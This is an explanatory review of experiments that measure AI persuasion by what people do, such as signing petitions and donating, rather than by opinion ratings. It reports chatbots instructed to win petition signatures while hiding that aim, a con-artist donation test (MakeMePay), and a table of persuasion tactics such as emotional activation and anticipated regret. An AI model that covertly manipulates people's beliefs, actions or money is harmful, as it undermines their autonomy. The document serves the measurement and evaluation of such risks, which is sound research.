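# Measuring AI persuasion by what people do: clicks, purchases and donations

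## What it means to measure persuasion by behaviour

Persuasion is communication that changes or strengthens what people believe or do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a persuasive message in seconds and argue with a person turn by turn. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how well these models persuade people. Most measure opinion by asking participants to rate a statement before and after they read a message or talk with a chatbot. A smaller group of studies measures action by recording whether people click on an advertisement, buy a product, sign a petition or give money.

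### Opinions, intentions and actions

An attitude is what a person thinks of something. Researchers usually record it as a rating on a scale, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and call that rating an attitude outcome. An intention is what the person says they will do. A behaviour is what they then do, in a form that leaves a record, and researchers call the recorded act a behavioural outcome. Somebody can strongly agree that child poverty is a disgrace, tell an interviewer that they will donate next month, and never donate. A study that measured only attitudes or intentions would count that person as persuaded.

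People usually have nothing at stake when they rate their views on a scale. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, point out that self-reported attitudes and intentions carry relatively large measurement errors, and they designed their experiment to address this. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a right or a wrong answer. Choosing a quiz answer is a modest form of behaviour, but it had financial consequences because the most accurate quiz takers earned a £10 bonus. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied 1,035 people who rated their beliefs straight after talking with a manipulative chatbot. It lists the lack of any later follow-up among its limitations and recommends that future work try behavioural measures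 such as willingness to pay.

A message can also affect opinion and action differently because the people whose minds it can change are often not the people it can get to act. Political scientists distinguish persuasion in the narrow sense, which wins over someone who disagreed or had no view, from mobilisation, which gets someone who already agreed to act. Advertisers make a similar distinction. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* contrasts direct-response advertisements, which urge the viewer to take an action, with persuasion advertisements, which are aimed at the undecided.

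*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots affected opinions and behaviour differently. In the study, chatbots talked to British adults about real petitions. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures and donations came mostly from people who had. The chatbot versions that shifted opinion most did not reliably produce the most signatures. Polls and signature counts are therefore poor substitutes for each other. A count can also miss people who were persuaded but never signed.

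### From impression to repeat gift

Online, an action usually comes at the end of a series of steps, and people drop out at each one. The first step is an impression, which is one showing of an advertisement. One person can account for five impressions without looking at any of them. Some people then click. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, and it includes clicks made out of interest, idle curiosity or annoyance, as well as accidental ones. Some of those who click then convert, meaning that they do what the advertiser wanted, such as buy, sign up or donate. The conversion rate is usually conversions divided by clicks, but some reports divide by impressions, and the two figures can differ a hundredfold.

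A donation counts as one conversion whether it is £2 or £200, so a charity also needs to record the amount. It needs to track repeat giving too, because a first gift of £20 is worth more from someone who gives every year than from someone who never gives again. Each step from click to repeat giving is easier to measure than the next, because more people reach it and they reach it sooner. That is why so many tests stop at the click and use it as a proxy outcome, a stand-in for the result that matters.

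Suppose a charity shows an advertisement once to each of 10,000 people. A hundred of them click, a click-through rate of 1%, and ten of those who click give money, a conversion rate of 10%. Two others in the group give without clicking, perhaps by going to the charity's site later, so 12 of the 10,000 donate, or 0.12%. The charity also shows an unrelated advertisement to another 10,000 people picked at random from the same pool, and six of them donate, or 0.06%.

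The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups, 0.06 percentage points. The relative change is 100%, because giving doubled. Both figures describe the same six extra gifts, and an advertiser will naturally prefer to quote the doubling. A relative change means little until the reader knows the starting rate. (With counts this small, luck alone could also produce the gap.)

### What the comparison group is for

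In the example, the charity would credit the advertisement with ten gifts if it relied on click records, but the advertisement caused only six. The charity needs the second group to discover this. Some people were going to give anyway, and they are also more likely than average to click on a charity's advertisement, so the raw count overstates the advertisement's effect. Swayable raises the same worry about political advertising, where high engagement may only mean that a message reached people who already agreed with it. Comparing people before and after a message does not solve the problem, because people also change for other reasons, such as the week's news or being asked the same question twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the message.

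The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the comparison group does. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a conversation with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling, so that any effect of chatting with a machine cancels out. Schoenegger and colleagues had theirs take the quiz alone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave theirs information cards that leaned towards one side. Their effect is therefore what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading, and it would probably look larger against a group that read nothing. Effect sizes from these studies should not be ranked together without adjusting for the different comparison groups.

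### The people who never engage

All of these experiments paid their participants to take part. Outside a study, a chatbot with an argument to make must first get somebody to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow a two-step model from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments measure acceptance only. Putting the steps together takes one multiplication:

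effect per person reached = share who engage × effect among those who engage

If 1% of the people who see an invitation start a conversation, and the conversation raises the share of those people who act by 20 percentage points, the effect across everyone who saw the invitation is 0.2 percentage points. Out of a thousand people who see it, ten start a conversation, and two more act than would have otherwise.

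Those inputs are close to measured values. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that petition signing rose 19.7 points among paid participants. The other input is close to a result from Chen and colleagues, who ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat with a political chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 typed at least one message and 73 (about 0.9%) typed at least two. The two results come from different countries and topics, so their product is only a rough guide.

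The multiplication also rests on assumptions that may be wrong. One is that volunteers respond as strongly as paid participants do. Chen and colleagues doubted this after reading the transcripts, because people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta. Another is that an invitation has no effect on the people who ignore it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a campaign contact that they had only read about. People rated the contact as less acceptable and trusted the organisation behind it less when it openly aimed to persuade, and also when it used a chatbot instead of a human campaigner. Using a chatbot did not consistently reduce their stated willingness to take part.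 These outcomes are also attitudes, but they suggest that the effect on the other 99% could be slightly negative, and a small loss among that many people can cancel a large gain among the 1%.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one person. They assumed that five in a hundred conversations produce a lasting change of view, as in their own survey experiment after five weeks. On that basis, the chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, depending on how people are recruited, compared with $100 for a YouTube video advertisement. This ranking depends heavily on how much of a video's survey effect they assume survives in the real world. The median estimate from the 12 experts they asked was 14%, but to be cautious they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming the chatbot keeps its whole effect. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.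 "Persuaded" here means agreeing with a policy on a survey, although they call the result a vote.

In a December 2025 preprint, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues that a message's total impact is the number of people exposed times the effect on each, so whichever factor varies more usually determines which messages have the most impact. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while persuasiveness rarely varies that much. Suppose an ordinary message reaches 10,000 people and persuades 2 in every 1,000, or 20 people. A message three times as persuasive with the same reach would persuade 60, while the ordinary message with a hundred times the reach would persuade 2,000.

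Research from before the chatbot era supports the premise that messages differ little. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders can make, such as telling a story or stressing losses over gains, and found that picking the better option made little difference (the typical correlation was about 0.10). But Tappin's claim is about what tends to vary, and a campaign that has already bought all the reach it can afford still gains from a better message.

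It is less settled whether AI changes people's exposure to persuasive messages. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns and that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, likewise stresses that persuasive messages compete for scarce attention. This view is harder to apply to assistants that people already open every day. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six chatbots in March 2025, and they expect the risk to grow as use does. A company that wanted its assistant to promote a product or cause would not need to buy an advertisement to reach the assistant's users.

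### How developers and institutes tested persuasion before

AI companies first tested for persuasion by measuring stated opinions rather than behaviour. In Anthropic's 2024 test, as Chen and colleagues describe it, people rated their support for a claim such as "College athletes should not be paid salaries", read an argument by a human or a model, and rated their support again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also used ratings, but on a far larger scale. Its paper *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political positions, which measured persuasion as the difference in opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. AISI noted that nobody knows to what extent people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

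OpenAI at first relied on people's impressions of text to measure persuasion. One of its tests compared its models' arguments with past human replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. AINews' *OpenAI's AI Models Are Now More Persuasive Than Most Reddit Users* reported that o3-mini, a model from early 2025, ranked as more persuasive than 82% of randomly selected human replies. That figure is a rank among arguments, not the share of readers who changed their minds. Chen and colleagues object to the use of raters in OpenAI's assessment of an earlier model, o1, because how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how well it works.

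OpenAI also simulated donations. *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the model's 2025 safety document, describes a test named MakeMePay in which one model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays a person who has just received $100. Across 1,000 conversations, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment 57% of the time, more than any other model tested. But deep research, OpenAI's research agent, took more money in total, 21% of the amount available, because GPT-4.5 had adopted a strategy of asking for only $2 or $3. The distinction between conversion and amount matters here again, since each measure ranks a different model first.

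The test leaves out nearly every other step in how people are influenced. GPT-4o has no real expenses and cannot ignore a message, and the system card doesn't report how often it would give money to a partner that was not trying to con it. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on how content is personalised, distributed and repeated over time.

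By 2026 at least one developer was measuring what people do. Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the manipulation results that Google published with its Gemini 3 model. They argue against using simulated users because manipulation succeeds only if a human changes. Their 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Those assigned to the model then talked with it for at least five exchanges, and everyone rated the belief again. Participants then faced two tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for a commitment of money. These tasks come much closer to measuring real-world action than belief ratings do. However, the participants were still crowd workers, and the five exchanges were compulsory, so the share who engaged was close to 100% by design.

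## Petition signing and the gap between opinion and action

In September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues paid British adults to talk with a chatbot and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition. They collected 8,000 responses in Study 1 and 9,950 in Study 2. These 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 were from people who had already taken part.

### From the first rating to the signature

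Software randomly assigned each person to one of eight petitions and to a type of conversation. Before the conversation, people rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions were live campaigns by British groups. For example, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament wanted action on the risk of nuclear war, the Electoral Reform Society wanted each party's share of seats in parliament to match its share of votes, Liberty opposed facial recognition, and Save the Children wanted to scrap the two-child limit on benefits. Study 2 kept six of the eight and added petitions on care for disabled children and on economic inequality. None of the ten petitions called for something like lower taxes or less immigration, so the results come mostly from causes on one side of British politics.

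About four in five participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest formed the control group and talked with a chatbot about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average, with about five turns. Everyone then rated the petition and the organisation again and was asked whether they wished to sign.

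People who said yes could open the petition in a pop-up window. To sign, they had to type their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and press the button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The names went to the petition's own website, and the researchers did not keep them. Signing also had a small lasting drawback, since campaign groups write to people who sign.

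The control group was given the same petitions and form. About 4% of people in Study 1 and 3% in Study 2 dropped out after assignment, and the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between models or strategies.

### What the conversations changed

In Study 1 the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. The study also recorded three other behaviours:

- **Giving from a bonus.** Each participant received a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, set at random, and could donate part of it to the organisation. People in the persuasion group gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus. Among people with £2 or £4 to give from, the difference was 12p.
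- **Clicking for the cause.** Participants could click the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned the organisation 3p. The persuasion group made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p.
- **Keeping or switching the charity.** At the end, people could leave the money they had raised with the organisation or redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The persuasion group was 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was.

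The clicking result is weak. Much of it came from the child poverty petition, and without that petition the effect was no longer statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the chatbots made people work harder for a cause. Whether participants keep the charity is much easier to change, because keeping it requires nothing of them.

Study 2 used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and prompts written to get people to act. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Participants also chose whether 25p went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither, and the persuasion group was 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation.

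The new prompts may explain only part of the increase from 12.8 to 19.7. One prompt used in both studies, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, raised signing by about 12 points in Study 1 and about 16 in Study 2. More than half of the increase therefore occurred without any change of strategy. The newer models, the two replacement petitions or chance could all have contributed.

Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments that measured petition signing. The effects in their own study were as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging campaigns, and often larger, although the reviewed experiments differed a great deal from one another. The researchers acknowledge that their participants were paid about £12 an hour to stay, whereas a canvasser has to get someone to stop and listen. Participants also signed minutes after the conversation,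 so the signatures don't show how long the new signers stayed interested.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

Study 2 compared eight persuasion strategies against a control group. The researchers took the strategies from the literature on persuasion and wrote each one into the model's instructions. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, and the control group had about 2,000.

| Strategy | Instruction to the chatbot | Rise in signing (points) |
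|---|---|---|
| Combined ("Mega") | Use any of the other seven, or none, as the conversation develops | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person make an if-then plan for when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
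| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show how one person's action produces a measurable result | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

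Every strategy worked, and the gap between the best and the worst was only 7.5 points. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone can put two equally good strategies about four points apart, so the combined prompt has no clear lead over if-then planning. Its lead over issue information is too large to dismiss as chance. Participants' ratings of what they had felt during the conversation suggest that the chatbots followed their different instructions, since each strategy tended to score highest on the feeling or thought it was meant to produce.

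Issue information came last on signing but at or near the top on attitudes. It had also been the strongest approach in the attitude experiments that AISI summarised. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported those experiments in full. There was an early sign of this difference between attitudes and signing in Study 1, where issue information raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread), compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts. The two had similar effects on signing, at about 12 and 13 points respectively.

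The other factual strategy, impact information, is to explain what a signature or a pound achieves. In a later fundraising test, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the model that competed against professional canvassers used only this strategy.

The eight strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not statistically significant. Yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A developer who tested only opinions would have judged some of these prompts harmless.

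In Study 1, conditions in which people reported learning more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15). In Study 2, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. This is good evidence that new information drives attitude change, but weaker evidence about what drives signing, because none of the eight strategies differed enough from the others to reveal a mechanism.

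### Supporters sign and doubters change their minds

One explanation for the split is that opinions moved mostly among non-supporters, while the extra signatures came mostly from prior supporters. In Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues defined prior supporters as people whose initial rating was above 5 out of 7.

Someone who already rates a petition at 7 cannot go any higher, so the limit of the scale could explain part of this pattern. The researchers checked for such ceiling effects and concluded that they did not explain the difference. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated in a study designed to test it.

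If the pattern holds, a strategy could do well in an opinion survey and badly in a signature count, or the reverse. Among 100 people, half of them supporters, a chatbot that offers new facts might bring ten doubters to mild agreement without getting any of them to sign. Another chatbot might skip the facts, ask the supporters to sign now, and gain ten signatures without changing anybody's opinion.

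Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who agree but have not yet acted may be the group of greatest concern for political influence.

### Are the two effects really unrelated?

The paper's boldest claim is that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour are uncorrelated. To test it, the researchers treated each version of the chatbot as one data point and compared how much it raised petition support with how much it raised signing. Study 1 had 15 versions, from five models and three types of prompt, and the correlation was 0.05. Study 2 had the eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rise together in perfect step, and 0 that knowing one gives no help in predicting the other.)

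Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The abstract reports "no evidence of a correlation", but a heading in the results calls the two effects "uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim. With so few data points, a study can easily miss a correlation that exists.

A confidence interval shows how easily. Correlations cannot go beyond 1 or −1, which makes their sampling errors lopsided, so statisticians first convert them to a scale where the errors are roughly symmetrical. This is the Fisher transformation, where *r* is the correlation and *n* the number of data points:

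*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with standard error 1/√(*n* − 3)

For Study 2, *r* = 0.18 converts to a Fisher *z* of 0.182, and eight data points give a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of *z*, from −0.695 to 1.059, which converts back to correlations from about −0.60 to 0.79. For Study 1, *z* = 0.050 and a standard error of 0.289 give correlations from about −0.47 to 0.55.

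These intervals are very wide. The Study 2 result is consistent with attitudes being either a good or a misleading guide to which strategy gets the most signatures. Even the Study 1 interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent data points and those 15 versions share five models and three types of prompt. If the true correlation is the same in both studies, pooling them gives an estimate of 0.09, with an interval from about −0.37 to 0.51. A study would need about 29 versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

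There is a second problem. Each data point is itself an estimate from a limited number of people, so some versions look better than they are and others worse. Random error of this kind blurs the ordering and pulls the correlation towards zero. The size of the pull depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation between versions that reflects real differences:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

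Suppose the true correlation between attitudes and signing is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for attitudes and 0.5 for signing. The researcher would then observe a correlation of about 0.38 on average.

A published test statistic gives a rough estimate of the reliability of the signing effects in Study 2. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing and obtained a chi-squared value of 22.42. If the strategies were equally effective, chance would produce a value of about 7. Noise therefore accounts for roughly 7/22.42, or 31%, of the variation in the signing effects, so their reliability is about 0.69. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.22. Correcting for noise in the attitude effects would raise it somewhat further, but those effects varied much more between strategies, so their reliability is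 probably higher.

The main weakness of Study 2 is its small number of strategies. Noise was probably a bigger problem in Study 1, which had only about 430 people per version and little difference in signing between its prompts. If all 15 versions were about equally good at getting signatures, there was little variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

Noise can also push a correlation up. The same people supply both the ratings and the signatures, so a version that happens to draw unusually persuadable people may look strong on both. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows the problem in 96 comparisons from Netflix, where errors shared between a short-term and a long-term measure exaggerated the correlation between treatment effects. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) separates the two parts:

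covariance of the estimates = covariance of the true effects + average covariance of the sampling errors

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and rescaling it to the range from −1 to 1 gives the correlation. In the petition study, the shared error probably raises the correlation, counteracting the shrinkage, but estimating by how much would require data on individuals.

This evidence rules out a near-perfect correlation between attitude effects and signing effects but not a moderate one, so "uncorrelated" is too strong a word. Anyone who wants to know which chatbot gets people to act should still count actions, as the paper advises, because even a true correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation in signing effects unexplained. The reversal for issue information is more convincing than either correlation because it is based on about a thousand people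 in that condition and several thousand in the others.

### What earlier research found about attitudes and behaviour

Older research gives more support to attitude measures. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies of 22 choices a persuader can make about a message. He found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide, and he recommends using them to test messages in advance because measuring behaviour is often impractical.

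Hackenburg and colleagues cite O'Keefe's article among works showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, which is strange because its main finding is that they usually do. Both results can still be right, because O'Keefe looked at patterns over hundreds of studies, and a rule that holds on average can fail for a particular set of eight prompts. The petition study also measured support for the petition, not the intention to sign it, so its results can't show whether a simple question such as "How likely are you to sign this today?" would have ranked the strategies correctly.

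Psychologists have long known that the wording of such questions matters. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* describes the psychologist Icek Ajzen's principle that an attitude measure predicts behaviour well only if it matches the behaviour in who acts, what they do, where and when. "I support this petition" only loosely matches "I will now enter my email address on this website". The two measures might have agreed better if the survey had asked about that act.

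People with more favourable attitudes towards a health behaviour are more likely to do it. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* pooled 86 tests and found that behaviour had medium-to-large correlations with both people's intentions and how pleasant they expected the behaviour to be. But these correlations are across people, whereas those in the petition study are across versions of a message. Supporters of a petition can be far more likely to sign it than opponents, even if the message that wins the most new supporters doesn't get the most signatures.

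*Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) is also often cited in this debate, but it compares laboratory results with field results rather than opinions with actions. Coppock and Green compared 21 pairs of treatment effects from 12 pairs of studies, each consisting of a laboratory experiment and a parallel field experiment. The rank correlation was 0.73, so interventions with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field. Many of the laboratory experiments also measured behaviour, such as how many computer mazes people solved. Only some pairs compared what people said with what they did, for example hypothetical donations with real ones.

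They also corrected an ordinary correlation for noise, with the same reliability formula as above, and published a figure of 0.80. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)* lowers it to 0.73, because the original calculation had squared the reliabilities by mistake. (That it now equals the rank correlation is a coincidence.)

A bigger worry is that pairs of studies may be published selectively. Coppock and Green illustrate this with eight invented pairs whose effects correlate at only 0.14, or at 0.76 if two of the pairs are left out. They therefore advise caution about their own result, which is only limited evidence that a chatbot's effect in a paid survey would carry over to ordinary life.

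The closest parallel to the petition study is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. There too, the most effective approach depended on the outcome measured. Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs the most, writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, and stirring negative emotions raised the intention to share information the most. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a task that planted real trees, and several reduced it.

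Researchers disagree about how much the gap between opinion and action should change their methods. In a 2025 exchange over another climate study, Dablander and colleagues argued that intervention studies must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed that intentions are distinct from behaviour but argued that changing behaviour is not the only valid goal. Their defence works for a study that claims only to have changed intentions. It is weaker for a safety test that measures only intentions, because the worry there is usually about what people will do.

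The petition findings may not extend to actions that take more effort. Signing took about a minute, and the AI barely affected clicking to plant trees, the only task in Study 1 that required sustained effort. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they measured demanded relatively little of participants, and they call for tests on higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination, diet and news consumption.

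## Donations as an outcome

Unlike a petition signature, a donation can vary in size and leaves the giver with less money. An experiment that records donations can therefore measure how much a message moved people as well as whether it moved them. Getting strangers to donate their own money is difficult, so most of these experiments give participants the money first.

### How a donation experiment works

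The researcher pays each participant a small bonus, shows them a message or starts a conversation, and then asks whether they want to give all or part of the bonus to charity. Participants keep the rest, and the researcher passes on the gifts. Economists call this a dictator game because one person alone decides how to divide the money. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment in which 345 people read an appeal for a sick girl, supposedly from either a human or an AI fundraiser, and divided 100 tokens between themselves and her. The researchers later converted the tokens into real money. The abstract of the study, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers*, calls the outcome "donation intentions", although participants divided real money rather than stating what they intended to give.

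The average gift has two parts:

average gift per person asked = share who give × average gift among givers

Suppose 100 people each receive £1. Without an appeal, 50 of them give 40p on average, or 20p per person across all 100. One appeal persuades ten more people to give 40p each, and another persuades the original 50 to give 48p each. Both raise the average across all 100 to 24p. A charity might prefer the first appeal, which would give it 60 supporters to write to instead of 50.

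The extensive margin is the share of people who give, and the intensive margin is the average amount per giver. The intensive margin can be misleading because it covers only people who chose to give. If an appeal persuades ten more people to give 10p each and has no effect on the 50 who would have given anyway, the average gift among givers falls from 40p to 35p, although nobody gave less. The average over everyone asked, with non-givers counted as zero, avoids this problem.

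In 2019, before chatbots could hold such conversations well, Wang and colleagues published PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label the strategies in all of them. The type of strategy did little to predict who donated, and appeals to guilt were associated with less giving. But the persuaders chose their own strategies and may have appealed to guilt because the other person was already refusing, so this association doesn't show that guilt reduced giving.

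### Claude against professional canvassers

Study 4 of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* randomly assigned people to a human or AI fundraiser. The human fundraisers were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI fundraiser was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Of the 2,888 people in the analysis, 1,528 chatted with Claude, 1,019 with a canvasser, and 341 with an AI about a neutral subject. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

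The researchers tried to give the canvassers a fair chance. They picked a charity the firm knew well, paid £140 an hour and offered prizes of £250 to £1,000 to the best four. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Conversations typically lasted about ten minutes, with five turns.

Compared with the control group, Claude raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The bonus was £1, so a thousand conversations with Claude would bring in about £213 more than a thousand neutral chats, and a thousand with canvassers would bring in about £66 more. In the petition study, chatbots raised giving by 4.9 points, less than a quarter of Claude's effect here, although the charities, models and prompts were different.

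The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p gap between the two (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p), because the control group was small and the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. If it were 11.6p and the gap stayed the same, Claude would be only about 2.3 times as effective.

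Claude did better than the canvassers on both margins. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher, and the average gift among givers was 12.9p higher. A little algebra shows which mattered more:

gap in average gift = (gap in share who give × average gift among Claude's givers) + (share of the canvassers' group who give × gap in average gift among givers)

Nobody could give more than £1, so the six extra donors in every hundred people can account for at most 6p of the AI's 14.7p advantage in average donation. At least 8.7p, or about 60%, must have come from larger gifts, which a count of donors would have missed. The split is approximate because the researchers adjusted each figure separately for differences between participants.

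### Were the canvassers at a disadvantage?

Professional canvassers usually talk to people, but in this study they had to type, and they could not paste in prepared answers or start writing while they waited for a reply. An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much such limits can matter. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

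That experiment measured opinions about policy. Study 4 had no slowed-down version of Claude, so nobody knows whether slowing it down would also have closed the donation gap. The researchers acknowledge that people may be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face. The comparison is fair for a charity deciding who should answer messages on its website, but it is a poor guide to replacing street canvassers, because a chatbot has no obvious way to start a conversation with a passer-by.

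Participants also rated their partner on seven things that might lead someone to donate, such as stirring emotion or helping to plan a donation. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, and its largest lead was on planning, which its instructions did not mention. The researchers suggest that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings do little to explain why Claude raised more.

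### What remained after four and a half months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, gave them a new £1 bonus and asked how much they wanted to donate to Save the Children. This was typically about four and a half months after participants first took part. The researchers detected no effect from either Claude or the canvassers. People who had talked with Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. The follow-up was not preregistered.

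That interval rules out a gap close to the original 14.7p. The effects on opinions also shrank a lot but did not disappear. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months but was still statistically significant.

The follow-up doesn't establish why the donation effect went away. Some people may have forgotten the conversation, while others may have felt they had already given enough. Either way, the conversation produced one gift and no sign of continued giving. A charity that wanted a second gift would probably have to ask again, and the study did not test whether a second conversation works as well as the first.

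A common objection to such experiments is that participants give to please the researcher. Everyone in Study 4 had the same chance to donate, so a general wish to look generous cancels out between the groups. But only some of them had just spent ten minutes hearing reasons to give, and they could easily guess what was expected. For the opinion experiments, the researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument doesn't apply to the donations, because the effect on them disappeared.

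Claude and the canvassers asked for money for the same charity, and participants did not know which kind of partner they had. Participants' wish to please is therefore a weaker explanation for the gap between the two than for either one's gain over the control group, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy.

### Written appeals that compete for the same money

In most fundraising, a charity posts or sends a one-way appeal. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether a language model writes better appeals than people do. American participants saw six short posts on one page, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

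GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Within each half, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to somebody else. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. The researchers rotated the charities so that each appeared in every condition across readers.

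In the first experiment, with 658 participants, 16 people trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, 164 members of the public wrote the human posts. They competed for $10 prizes and wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves. The average AI post received 13.3% of the bonus and the average human post 10.5%. The differences are statistically significant but very small in money, at about 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent per post.

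Personalisation had mixed results:

- In the first experiment, accurate tailoring brought in no significantly larger gifts than a generic post, while false tailoring reduced them by about 0.14 of a cent.
- In the second, accurately tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones.

Caffier and colleagues advise charities to use generic text if they doubt their data about a reader. The donation results only partly support that advice, since false tailoring barely reduced donations in the second experiment. It had a clearer effect on participants' opinions of the AI's posts. They liked falsely tailored posts less and rated them as less persuasive.

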